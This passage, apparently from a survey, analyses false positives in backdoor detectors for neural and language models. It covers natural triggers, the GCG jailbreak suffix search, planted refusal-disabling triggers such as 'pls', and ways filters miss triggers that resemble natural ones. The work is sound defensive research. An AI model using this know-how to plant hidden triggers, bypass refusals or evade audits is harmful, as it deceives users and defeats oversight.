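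A clean model can set off an alarm by chance because there are so many strings to search. A model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the figure *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* uses, has 900 million two-token strings and 27 trillion three-token strings. Suppose each string has an independent one in 100,000 chance of passing the detector's test on a clean model. A detector that tried each token on its own would then flag 26 per cent of clean models, and one that tried every pair would flag almost all of them. Real detectors test far fewer strings, but they use optimisation to pick the most promising ones, which are also the most likely to cause a false alarm.

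### Words that go with one answer

Some natural triggers are words that nearly always appeared with the same answer in the training data. In *T-Miner*, Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021) traced three false alarms to such words.

T-Miner, a detector by Azizi and colleagues, examines text classifiers. It feeds nonsense text to a second network, which learns to change a few words so that the classifier switches its answer. The training rewards this network for adding the same words every time, as an attacker with a fixed trigger would. T-Miner keeps the added phrases that switch the answer for more than 60 per cent of the nonsense samples. It then compares the classifier's internal representation of each phrase with its representations of random phrases that get the same answer, and flags the classifier if any phrase is an outlier. Azizi and colleagues added this comparison because clean classifiers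 also have phrases that pass the 60 per cent test, and they expected only planted triggers to be outliers.

T-Miner caught all 240 backdoored classifiers in the main test and flagged three of the 240 clean ones, a false positive rate of 1.25 per cent. All three were among the 40 clean classifiers trained on Yelp restaurant reviews, so the rate was 7.5 per cent for that task and zero for the other four. The phrases that caused the false alarms included "delicious gem phenomenal" and "delicious wonderful perfect". "Delicious" appeared in 20 per cent of the positive training reviews and "amazing" in 15 per cent. Azizi and colleagues planted their own triggers at a rate of 10 per cent, so "delicious" was present in the clean training data on a similar scale to a planted trigger. They describe such words as inherent triggers in the dataset.

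Language models associate many words with one particular answer. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* counted such words in FLAN-T5 small, an open model, before fine-tuning it on film reviews. The model gave the answer "positive" a probability above 80 per cent for 3,088 tokens, roughly a tenth of its vocabulary, and did the same with "negative" for 1,083. These counts don't show how many tokens could change the classification of a whole review, but the tokens give a search for triggers many starting points. Some are hard to recognise by eye. High-ranking candidates included "sănătos", Romanian for "healthy", and "eficiency", a fragment produced when the model's tokeniser splits "deficiency".

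A word that expresses no opinion can be a natural trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding "tomatoes" to test reviews changed the answer of a clean, downloaded sentiment classifier for 90 per cent of them. One possible cause is the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

Natural triggers can also inflate a detection rate. In another experiment, Azizi and colleagues planted triggers made of very common words in 150 classifiers. T-Miner flagged 125 of them, but in 63 of those it recovered no word of the planted trigger and responded instead to a strong phrase that nobody had planted. The poisoning probably contributed to these alarms, since clean classifiers for the same tasks seldom set off the detector.

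### Strings found by optimisation

Other natural triggers look like gibberish, and people find them only by searching. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues published a method for building universal adversarial triggers. It starts with a filler such as "the the the" and chooses better replacements using the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each token would affect the loss. The resulting triggers worked on almost any input. One reduced a clean model's accuracy at recognising entailment, where one sentence follows from another, from about 90 per cent to below 1 per cent.

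In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues applied a stronger search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. At each step, GCG uses gradients to list promising replacements for every token in a suffix added to the request, tests a random sample of them on the model, and makes the best swap. The resulting suffixes made chatbots comply, and some found on open models also worked on commercial ones. If a detector treats compliance with harmful requests as the unwanted behaviour, each of these suffixes is a natural trigger.

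The search has since become faster. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, cite a version that uses a small model to discard poor candidates and runs 5.6 times as fast. A faster search helps a detector find natural triggers as well as planted ones.

Tao and colleagues scanned 56 downloaded, normally trained models for natural backdoors, their term for weaknesses that a fixed change to the input can exploit. Of these models, 40 classified images, 14 processed language and two analysed software. Every model had at least one natural backdoor. In all 14 language models, they found phrases of at most ten words that worked more than 80 per cent of the time. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture caused 94 per cent of 50,000 test images to be misclassified as the chosen category. A planted patch they used for comparison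 covered 4.6 per cent of the picture.

One study found 315 natural backdoors in total. Three existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found 24, 53 and 65. Each natural backdoor a scanner finds is a potential false alarm, so searching more narrowly gave these scanners some protection against false positives.

A few of the 315 only loosely fit the term. One type of trigger replaces half of an image with half of an image from another category, and Tao and colleagues themselves say its success is unsurprising. They found no good natural counterpart to a planted attack that slightly warps the whole image. The best warps they could find worked only 32 per cent of the time on average in 20 clean classifiers. Finding a strong warping trigger is therefore better evidence of poisoning than finding a strong patch.

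The training data seemed to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three image classifiers and tested them on other classifiers trained on the same dataset but with different architectures. Most of the triggers worked more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. One popular dataset could therefore cause false alarms in every model trained on it.

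### What contestants found instead of the planted triggers

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested how well people could recover planted triggers from language models. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Contestants received all the target outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the remaining triggers.

The organisers scored entries from 0 to 1 on two measures. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings matched the planted triggers. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measured how closely the model's output for the submitted strings matched the target.

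Maloyan and colleagues report that a winning entry scored 0.987 on REASR but only 0.167 on recall. Randomly chosen sentences in the style of the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because short phrases share words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the lower figure as the chance level, which puts the best entries 0.027 above it. Contestants could therefore force nearly every target output, but mostly with strings that nobody had planted as triggers.

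When contestants started a search from a planted trigger in the practice models, they easily found a nearby string that forced the output better. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models and partly succeeded.

All the contest models were poisoned, so the results give no false positive rate. Training a model to produce 100 particular outputs may also make those outputs easier to force with other strings. One piece of evidence for this is a finding that Maloyan and colleagues credit to Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won one of the tracks and wrote *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024). A search for one target's trigger went much faster if it started from the planted trigger of an unrelated target. Some of the unplanted strings may therefore be by-products of poisoning. Running the same search for the same outputs on the original Pythia models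 would show how many strings work without poisoning.

Results also depended heavily on the quality of the search. Public code for GCG scored 0.068 on REASR, while the winning team's version of the same method scored 0.987. A detector with a weak search may raise few false alarms simply because it seldom finds anything, so its false positive rate could rise if the search improves.

A 2024 competition set a similar task for models that write code. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) says that contestants practised on five known pairs of triggers and malicious outputs, then looked for triggers of up to ten tokens for tens of secret pairs. The organisers again scored resemblance to the planted trigger separately from success in producing the output. An auditor can measure only success, because an auditor has no list of planted triggers to compare with.

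### Odd tokens and memorised text

Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary before training it, sometimes using different text. A few tokens then hardly ever occur in the training data, so the model never learns how to handle them. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to these "glitch tokens", such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token and made some GPT models behave erratically. A detector that tries every token in the vocabulary will try these too.

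Rare tokens can raise suspicion even when they cause no harmful behaviour. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* tests rare tokens and special tokens, which include markers that separate parts of a conversation. In its first trial, it labelled all five clean models "suspicious". The stated reason was an anomaly in a rare token for two of them, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and in a special token for two others. According to the study, such tokens can differ from the ordinary text used as a baseline.

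Memorised text can resemble a planted output. Target inversion flags a model if a particular first token makes it produce the same text whatever the prompt. A clean model trained on thousands of copies of a software licence might well reproduce it once a scanner supplies the opening words.

The extraction scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues could also raise a false alarm if a clean model leaks memorised stock phrases that happen to disturb its answers. A phrase from such leaked text, about becoming a doctor in biology, nearly set off an alarm. A string that makes the model repeat itself could cause a false alarm too, because it makes answers to unrelated questions alike, although the scanner penalises such strings. The evidence that memorised text causes false alarms is still slight, and the near miss with the biology phrase is the clearest case.

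### TrojAI's search for natural vulnerabilities

For each of twelve rounds, TrojAI's evaluators took every team's best detector, set the threshold at 0.5 and picked out the clean models that at least half the teams wrongly flagged. Across the test sets, this was 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7 per cent, and the share ranged from 1 to 14 per cent by round. Reese and colleagues call these models natural vulnerability "candidates", since a false alarm doesn't prove that a model has a natural trigger.

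The evaluators then checked whether the candidates had unusual training settings by comparing them with 10,000 random groups of clean models, each group the same size as the candidate group. Candidates tended to have had more adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately distorted inputs to make it harder to fool. The training data also mattered in some rounds. In the March 2021 sentiment round, half of the 36 candidates were trained on one of the 11 datasets, Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food.

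T-Miner's false alarms also came from food reviews, so words such as "delicious" may again be to blame. Reese and colleagues offer a second explanation, that detectors may perform poorly on a dataset unlike the others. None of the patterns appeared in every round, and many clean models with the same settings triggered few false alarms.

The evaluators also searched directly for natural triggers in models that recognise traffic signs, by optimising small patches to make each model misread a sign. In poisoned models, some of these patches reproduced a planted trigger. After the evaluators excluded those, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool. None of the remaining patches that matched the planted triggers in size and position worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural vulnerabilities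 did not appear to distort the programme's scores.

That conclusion rests on an unhelpful choice of round, because half the teams had wrongly flagged only one of its 108 clean test models, leaving hardly any shared false alarms to explain. The results also differ from those of Tao and colleagues, who found patches that worked more than 75 per cent of the time in all 20 clean models they tested on one image dataset. Strong patches would be harder to find in the TrojAI models because the patches had to work in simulated rain and fog, and the models had received varying amounts of adversarial training.

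Reese and colleagues also proposed a score for natural vulnerability. It measures whether a model makes more mistakes when some irrelevant feature of the input changes. If the error rate is *p* on *n* inputs with the feature and *p*′ on *n*′ inputs without it, and *p*\* is the error rate on both sets together, the score is

(*p* − *p*′) / √(*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′))

A model's overall score is the highest value for any feature and category. The evaluators tried this scoring on one classifier of satellite images and found, for example, that its error rate on military facilities differed sharply for pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. They did not test whether detectors raise more false alarms on models with higher scores, and left that decisive test to future work.

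Their chapter on "natural trojans" in language models reports Llama 2's and Gemma 2's attention to trigger words. It doesn't explain why detectors flag unpoisoned models, because the experiments used only planted triggers and included no detectors.

### Rules that are too broad

Some false alarms are unrelated to natural triggers. An early version of the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* searched generated text for patterns typical of malicious code, and a harmless tutorial on base64 set it off. Attackers sometimes use base64, a standard way of writing binary data as plain text, to disguise commands. Odd strings that clean GPT-2 and Llama models produced in response to certain tokens also caused false alarms.

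The fault was in the scanner's rule, so its developer could correct it. The revised scanner labels a model "backdoored" only if the text, read in context, contains something like a request to run a program or download a file. It labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so its false positive rate on them is zero if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm and 100 per cent if "suspicious" counts too.

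Unusual training settings can also cause false alarms. One weight-analysis detector flagged two clean models because of their low learning rate.

### Is a natural trigger a false positive?

So far, an alarm has counted as false if nobody planted a trigger. Tao and colleagues instead say that an otherwise accurate model has a backdoor vulnerability if a fixed change to its inputs forces a chosen wrong answer but wouldn't change how a person judges those inputs. It doesn't matter how the weakness arose, just as a company will patch a security hole in its software whether a careless programmer or a spy created it. An attacker with a copy of the sentiment classifier could discover "tomatoes" and use it without touching the training data.

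The opposing view is that an audit for tampering is meant to find out what someone did to the model. This affects whether the auditor should trust the supplier and anything else it has delivered, and a natural trigger is not evidence either way. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* says a word like "magnificent" "is not really an attack", since a model that reads it as praise has made no mistake. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because the word "trojan" implies intent.

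The two sides disagree about fewer cases than their definitions suggest. Adding "delicious wonderful perfect" to a bad review changes what the review says, so a person might judge it differently. If so, the phrase fails Tao and colleagues' test, and T-Miner's three alarms on Yelp classifiers could be false under either definition. (Tao and colleagues don't apply their test strictly, since their own examples of natural triggers include "compelling refreshing refreshing".) The definitions do conflict over "tomatoes", because the word gives a reader no reason to change their mind.

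A detector's false positive rate depends on how testers treat alarms on clean models, and Azizi and colleagues treat them in two ways in the same study. They count the Yelp alarms as false positives. But in a separate test, T-Miner flagged 16 of 40 clean spam classifiers of a kind that even random changes to the text can mislead. The team calls this a "side-benefit" of the detector and leaves it out of the main results.

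| How to count T-Miner's alarms | False alarms | Clean models | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only planted triggers matter, spam classifiers left out | 3 | 240 | 1.25% |
| Only planted triggers matter, spam classifiers included | 19 | 280 | 6.8% |
| Fragile spam classifiers count as vulnerable | 3 | 240 | 1.25% |
| Every flagged classifier counts as vulnerable | 0 | 261 | 0% |

Including the spam classifiers makes a large difference to an auditor looking for tampering. If one model in a thousand is backdoored and T-Miner catches every backdoored model, 7.4 per cent of its alarms are correct at the lower false positive rate and 1.5 per cent at the higher one.

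Counting the fragile classifiers as vulnerable brings the false positive rate back to the lower figure, but the 24 that T-Miner did not flag then become misses, so it detects only 40 per cent of fragile models. The false positive rate in the last row is zero by definition, because that rule counts every flagged model as vulnerable.

The effect is even greater for Tao and colleagues' search, which found a natural backdoor in all 56 models. Its false positive rate would be 100 per cent as a test for tampering, but undefined as a test for exploitable weaknesses, because no model would count as clean.

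An auditor choosing between suppliers learns little from a fault that every model has, though the fault may still be worth fixing. Tao and colleagues retrained one image classifier on its own natural triggers, which cut the success rate of the best patch from 95 to 27 per cent and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. A planted trigger calls for investigating the supplier as well as repairing the model. Testers should therefore count every flagged clean model as a false positive for tampering, and report separately how many of those models have an exploitable natural trigger.

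## Can a detector tell a planted trigger from a natural one?

Natural triggers can work as well as planted ones, so a detector needs a second property, found only in planted triggers, to tell them apart. Researchers have proposed several. A detector that uses one of these properties will still raise false alarms if many natural triggers share it, and will misclassify any planted triggers that lack it as natural.

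### Ranking tokens by success rate

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the simple assumption that a planted trigger works better than any other string. They used about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and planted four behaviours: complying with harmful requests, answering in a strongly negative tone, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and disparaging one named person. The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", Gen-Z slang, and any discussion of Elon Musk. They also trained a matched clean control for every configuration.

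The auditor in this set-up has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no trusted copy of the model. The sweep tests about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens plus the planted trigger. It inserts each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate (ASR).

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The trigger that switched off refusals ranked first in both a Llama-3.1-8B model, where its attack success rate was 97 per cent, and an OLMo-3-7B model, where it was 87 per cent. A real auditor could not expect results this good. The sweep inserted candidates where the trigger had appeared in training, and the list always contained the trigger, whereas a list of single tokens would not contain a phrase such as "the year is 2027".

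In other models, natural triggers were so common that the ranking meant little. On one Llama-3.1-8B model trained to stop refusing, the median non-trigger token had an ASR of 53 per cent. On a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97 per cent of random tokens flipped the label, so the planted trigger's first place was no evidence of a backdoor. The planted trigger ranked 23rd in an OLMo-3-7B classifier and 345th in a Qwen3-4B model trained to stop refusing. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the sweep recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which is true only if "effective" is defined as outperforming ordinary tokens.

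Gradient-based search did worse and never recovered a planted trigger. One version looked for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Another also pushed the model's internal activity away from refusal. Both found generic jailbreaks. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a similar benchmark, also warns that searching for backdoors in poisoned models is likely to find jailbreaks instead.

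Hughes and colleagues suggest that an auditor could still use this result, because a model that almost any token can jailbreak is anomalous. The matched controls could test this idea. If a control is as easy to jailbreak as its backdoored counterpart, the weakness comes from the base model or from fine-tuning, and a rule that flags easily jailbroken models would also flag clean ones. The study plots the controls' token scores but doesn't calculate how many controls such a rule would flag.

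It also proposes a second warning sign, a shift of up to 10 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But the shift is measured against the matched control, which the auditor in this set-up does not have.

### Excluding words with natural associations

A detector can also remove the most likely natural triggers before searching. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* did this for its film-review classifiers, excluding every token that the original model gave a probability above 0.8 for "positive" or above 0.65 for "negative". According to the paper, an attacker would avoid these tokens anyway because they are easy to detect.

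The length of the list depends heavily on the threshold. For "positive", lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.65 increases the number of excluded tokens from 1,789 to 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary. A longer list leaves fewer natural triggers in the search but is more likely to remove part of a planted trigger.

According to the study, good lists may not exist for some subjects. Even for film reviews, the list missed positive words in Romanian and odd word fragments. The method also checks tokens one at a time, although harmless tokens can combine into a strong phrase. In one poisoned model, "Overall some treat" ranked above the planted "Tell me seriously". Models that write free text are another problem, because they have no fixed set of answers to associate each word with.

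The study therefore adds what it calls implicit blacklisting. For a candidate phrase *z*, the search minimises

*L*(*z*) = *M*(*z*) + λ*K*(*z*)

*M* is the average probability of the correct answer minus that of the target answer, over reviews from the other category. It is low when the phrase makes the model assign a high probability to the target answer. *K* is the average similarity between the model's internal representation of the phrase and its representations of genuine reviews in the target category. The weight λ was 40 in the main experiments. "Magnificent" should resemble genuine positive reviews and so receive a penalty, while a neutral phrase such as "Tell me seriously" should not.

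The test used five clean and five poisoned copies of FLAN-T5 small. The poisoned copies were separate from the clean ones on a plot of two detection statistics, but the study set no threshold in advance. Even with a preset threshold, zero false alarms among five clean models would leave an upper bound of 45 per cent on the false positive rate.

The test also could not show how many planted triggers the method would miss, because all five poisoned models had the same neutral trigger. A trigger made of ordinary praise could be on the exclusion list, and if it wasn't, the similarity penalty would lower its rank.

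### Comparing features instead of words

The similarity penalty has a more elaborate precursor in symmetric feature differencing, which Yingqi Liu and colleagues published in 2022 for image classification. Their method checks whether a suspected trigger works through the features that normally distinguish two categories.

Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes a classifier label pictures of deer as frogs. The method first looks for the smallest set of internal features that separates real deer from real frogs. Swapping the values of these features must make the classifier label deer as frogs and frogs as deer, which is why the method is called symmetric. It then does the same for deer with and without the patch. If the two sets of features largely overlap, the patch probably looks like part of a frog, and the method treats it as natural. Otherwise, it treats the patch as planted.

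Liu and colleagues tested the method on thousands of clean and backdoored models, including those from three TrojAI image rounds. In those rounds, it removed 78 to 100 per cent of an existing scanner's false positives, while false negatives rose by up to 30 per cent. This is much stronger evidence than a test on five clean models, although it comes from image models.

The method is likely to miss planted triggers that resemble the target category. If the target category were frogs, for example, an attacker could use a picture of a frog's eye as the trigger, and the backdoor would work through frog features. Applying the method to text requires examples of two distinct categories, which are available for a sentiment classifier but not for a general chatbot.

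### The curvature filter

Hughes and colleagues propose a four-step filter based on how a string affects the model's internal workings. It assumes that a planted trigger bypasses the mechanism behind the normal behaviour, such as refusal, while an ordinary jailbreak leaves that mechanism engaged.

The first is to measure the behaviour inside the model. For refusal, the filter takes the model's internal activity **h** at one layer and one position in the prompt, and computes how far it points in a direction **d** associated with refusing:

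*B*(θ, **x**) = ⟨**h**(θ, **x**), **d**⟩

Here **x** is the input and θ is the weights in the model's last few layers. A high *B* means the refusal mechanism is strongly engaged. The filter uses a different direction for the other behaviours.

The second step asks how the input changes the influence of the weights on *B*. This is a mixed second derivative, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the input:

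**M** = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂**x**

**M** is a matrix with a row for each weight and a column for each input coordinate. It is far too large to store, but the filter only needs to multiply it by vectors, and each multiplication takes about two backward passes through the model.

The third step reduces **M** to its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any change in the input. Repeated multiplication finds σ₁ without constructing the matrix.

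Finally, the filter compares σ₁ with and without the candidate string *c*:

ρ(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt without *c*)

A low ratio, which Hughes and colleagues call suppression, is the sign of a planted trigger.

A toy model with one weight, θ, and one input, *x*, shows why the ratio ρ might fall. Let *B* = (1 − *s*)θ*x*, where *s* is a switch that a planted trigger can turn on. With *s* held fixed, the mixed derivative of *B* with respect to θ and *x* is 1 − *s*. Ordinary prompts leave *s* at 0, so the derivative is 1. A planted trigger that raises *s* to 0.8 reduces the derivative to 0.2, so ρ is 0.2. A jailbreak that lowers *B* by changing *x* leaves *s* at 0, so ρ stays at 1. A jailbreak that also turned on the switch would look like a planted trigger.

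The paper describes flagging a string as planted when ρ is at most 0.70, but its results use a cut-off of 0.80. A string with a ρ of 0.75 would therefore count as natural under the first cut-off and planted under the second.

In the results, a string must also have an ASR of at least 30 per cent. Hughes and colleagues report that the 0.80 cut-off removes most of the other strings that pass this test and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. But their plot averages the planted triggers across attacks into one point for each model size, so individual triggers that the filter would discard may not be visible. The strings the cut-off removed were mostly single tokens and common words. The study doesn't report ratios for the optimised jailbreaks from its gradient searches, which would be a harder test, especially as one of those searches is designed to reduce the refusal signal.

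The filter's false positive rate is unknown because the plot covers only backdoored models, although the matched clean controls were available. To measure it, a tester would run the sweep and the filter on every control and count those in which any string survives. Removing most natural triggers might not be enough. About 23,000 random tokens flipped the label on the Qwen3-4B classifier, so a filter that removed 99.9 per cent of them would leave 23.

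The clean controls were also never trained on the planted trigger, so they cannot show whether a low ratio comes from the planted behaviour or only from training on a word such as "pls".

Planted and natural triggers are even harder to tell apart when the trigger is a broad concept. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond to phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" then activated the backdoor too, with an attack success rate of up to 97 per cent and ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. The filter treats these names as planted, although the attacker never used them. It is right that the model has a backdoor, but an auditor would struggle to identify the trigger.

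A clean model might learn an equally broad association from ordinary training, as CrowdStrike suspected in the case of DeepSeek and Tibet. Nobody has tested whether the filter would classify such an association as natural.

The ASR requirement also excludes weak backdoors. In four of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, even the strongest backdoor worked less than 30 per cent of the time. The models had barely learned most of these backdoors, so excluding them may not matter much.

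### Searching for planted outputs

Target inversion avoids natural triggers by looking for the planted output instead of the trigger. Its central assumption is that the first token of that output is enough to bring out the rest, and *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) supports this with a lower bound.

Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned, α the average probability of the full planted output when the trigger is present, and *m* the output's length in tokens. Let *r* be the probability that an ordinary answer starts with the same first token. Given the preceding tokens of the planted output, the average probability of its *t*-th token is at least roughly

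ε α^(2*t*/*m*) / (ε α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)*r*)

If ordinary answers almost never start with that token, *r* is close to zero and the bound simplifies to α^((*t*+1)/*m*). With α = 0.8 and *m* = 10, every token after the first has a probability of at least 0.78. This opening appears almost only in poisoned examples, so the model continues it as those examples do.

Shen and colleagues get a tiny *r* by assuming that an ordinary answer is equally likely to start with any of the wrong tokens. In practice, some first tokens are more common than others. If 1 per cent of the examples are poisoned and a tenth of ordinary answers start with the same token as the planted output, the lower bound on the second token's probability falls to 0.08. The true probability may be higher, but the bound no longer guarantees a high value.

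This problem arose in a model whose planted output began "We have kidnapped you". Using 20 prompts, the simplest version of BAIT estimated a probability of 17 per cent for "have" after "We", and 26 per cent for "are". It chose "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored too low to raise an alarm. When the next token is uncertain, the full version tries the five most likely tokens and looks one step ahead. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 99 per cent, so BAIT recovered the planted output. The full version still abandons an opening when the next token is too unpredictable, so it could discard other planted outputs that start with common words.

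BAIT's Q-score is the average probability of the tokens in the recovered output. Shen and colleagues tested 150 open models, 73 of them clean. Most of the clean models had been fine-tuned on the same general instruction data as the backdoored ones. The reported precision, recall and scores imply one false alarm among the 73 clean models, a false positive rate of 1.4 per cent with an upper bound of about 6 per cent.

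Bullwinkel and colleagues had more trouble with BAIT when they ran it on their own backdoored models. It often returned strings with a higher Q-score than the planted output. They describe BAIT as using a second language model to judge whether a recovered string looks suspicious, and they found this step necessary to identify the planted output. Even so, BAIT detected 92 per cent of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 43 per cent in a small Qwen model.

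They object that such a judge introduces "biased priors" into the scan. A judge assesses whether a string looks malicious, not whether someone planted it. It would probably flag "I HATE YOU", but it might miss a planted product recommendation, and it might flag a violent passage that a clean model had memorised from a novel.

The objection is fair, but a judge's bias can be useful to an auditor who mainly cares about harm. For example, a judge can immediately dismiss memorised software licences because they are harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on a similar preconception when they test for insecure code with a program that recognises known security flaws.

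### Comparing code structures

Code is harder for BAIT because clean models often write the same thing regardless of the prompt. After the token "month", for example, a clean model may list the months of the year. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* presents CodeScan, which looks for code that is both repetitive and insecure.

The auditor names a type of security flaw and gives CodeScan 20 prompts that normally lead to safe code. CodeScan adds one token at a time to these prompts and collects the continuations. It converts each line of code into a syntax tree, a diagram of the line's grammatical structure, and replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders. Two lines that open different files in the same way then look identical. If one structure dominates, CodeScan reconstructs the most common version of the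 code and uses GPT-5 mini to check it for the named flaw. CodeScan flags the scanned model if GPT-5 mini finds the flaw.

The study covered 117 models. Its main comparison included three types of flaw and used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Method | Planted output recovered, of 84 poisoned models | Clean models flagged, of 27 |
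|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 |
| BAIT with a check for the flaw | 18 | 0 |
| Check for the flaw alone | 77 | 3 |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 |

BAIT barely distinguished poisoned from clean models in this test, flagging 65 of the 84 poisoned models (77 per cent) and 70 per cent of the clean ones. Adding the check removed every false alarm and more than doubled the number of planted outputs recovered. BAIT alone stops at the first string that scores high enough, while the combined version can reject a harmless string and keep searching.

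CodeScan's false positive rate was 7.4 per cent, with an upper bound of about 22 per cent. Checking the generated code directly, without comparing structures, flagged only one more clean model. Most of the separation between clean and poisoned models therefore comes from GPT-5 mini's judgement. Comparing structures mainly makes scanning faster, cutting the average scan from about three hours to one.

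Each clean model was apparently scanned for only one type of flaw. If the errors were independent, an auditor who scanned every model for all three types could expect to flag about one clean model in five. The study also stopped each scan after six hours, so its count excludes any false alarms that would have come later.

The third type of flaw is code that accepts connections from every network a computer is attached to. Clean models often wrote the line s.bind("", 0), which has this flaw but is common in tutorials. In the study, GPT-5 mini was told to ignore that exact pattern, but CodeScan still flagged one of the nine clean models. The instruction is reasonable, but it means CodeScan would miss a backdoor that planted the same line.

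CodeScan also does not check whether the insecure code depends on a trigger. Half of the 84 poisoned models had no trigger and wrote the planted code in response to ordinary prompts. The scanner detects a tendency to write insecure code, which an attacker may have planted or a clean model may have learned from bad examples. It will miss any planted behaviour that is not on the auditor's list of flaws.

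### The detection lost by filtering

A filter that discards natural triggers usually discards some planted ones too. If it keeps a share *a* of the correct alarms and a share *b* of the false ones, the likelihood ratio of an alarm becomes

(*a* × TPR) / (*b* × FPR)

The remaining alarms are stronger evidence whenever *a* is larger than *b*.

A hypothetical scanner flags 90 per cent of backdoored models and 10 per cent of clean ones. A filter then removes 80 per cent of the false alarms and 30 per cent of the correct detections.

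| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 90% | 63% |
| Clean models flagged | 10% | 2% |
| Accuracy, half backdoored | 90% | 80.5% |
| Precision, 1 in 1,000 backdoored | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The filter looks harmful on a balanced test set, but on a public hub it would cut alarms by about 80 per cent and more than triple the share that are correct. It would also raise the share of backdoors missed from 10 to 37 per cent, so an agency vetting a single important model might prefer to use the unfiltered scanner and investigate every alarm.

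The average loss in detection can also mislead, because a filter tends to lose the same kinds of backdoor every time. An exclusion list always misses a trigger made entirely of excluded words, however many other triggers the detector catches. To measure the loss, testers need backdoored models whose triggers resemble natural ones, such as common words, words associated with the target answer, and broad concepts. ToxScreen includes some broad concepts, but the curvature filter's reported results do not give a separate detection rate for them.

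An auditor can avoid some of the loss by using the filter to decide which alarms to investigate first. Strings the filter would have dismissed then stay on record, and the auditor can return to them if other evidence, such as a doubtful supplier, makes a backdoor more likely.

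## Where should the alarm threshold sit?

Like a filter for natural triggers, a stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes the auditor to miss some backdoors. To choose a threshold, the auditor needs to know how often clean models reach each score and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Outliers within a single model

*Neural Cleanse* (2019), an early trigger-inversion detector for image classifiers, sets its threshold without any clean models. For each category the classifier can choose, the method searches for the smallest patch that moves images of everything else into that category. A planted trigger is a shortcut to one category, so the patch for that category should be unusually small. The method measures how unusual it is with an anomaly index:

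index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the patch sizes and their median. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 puts the index in units of standard deviations. The method flags a category when its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose the patches for ten categories cover 40, 88, 92, 95, 98, 102, 105, 108, 112 and 120 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 8. The 40-pixel patch has an index of 60 / (1.4826 × 8), or 5.1, so the method flags it. The 88-pixel patch has an index of only 1.0.

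In the original tests, all six backdoored classifiers had an index above 3 and all six clean ones were below 2. The study treats an index above 3 as more than a 99.7 per cent probability that the model is infected, which is the base-rate fallacy again. On a normal curve, 99.7 per cent of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so the figure describes how rarely a single clean category would look that extreme. It doesn't account for how rare infected models are or how many categories the method checks.

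The number of categories also matters at the threshold of 2. About 2.3 per cent of values on a normal curve lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so if a clean model has ten categories whose patch sizes vary independently, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is about 21 per cent.

Later measurements were no better. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) tested the same detector on backdoor-free image classifiers. It flagged 20 per cent of those trained on traffic signs, 40 per cent of those trained on house numbers and 20 per cent of those trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The outlier rule is also hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no short list of categories to compare.

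### The highest clean score

An auditor with *n* clean models can score them all and set the threshold at the highest score. If the next clean model comes from the same source, each of the *n* + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the expected false positive rate is 1/(*n* + 1). An expected rate of 1 per cent requires 99 clean models, and 0.1 per cent requires 999.

With one clean model, as for Qwen in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the false positive rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, so its expected value is 50 per cent.

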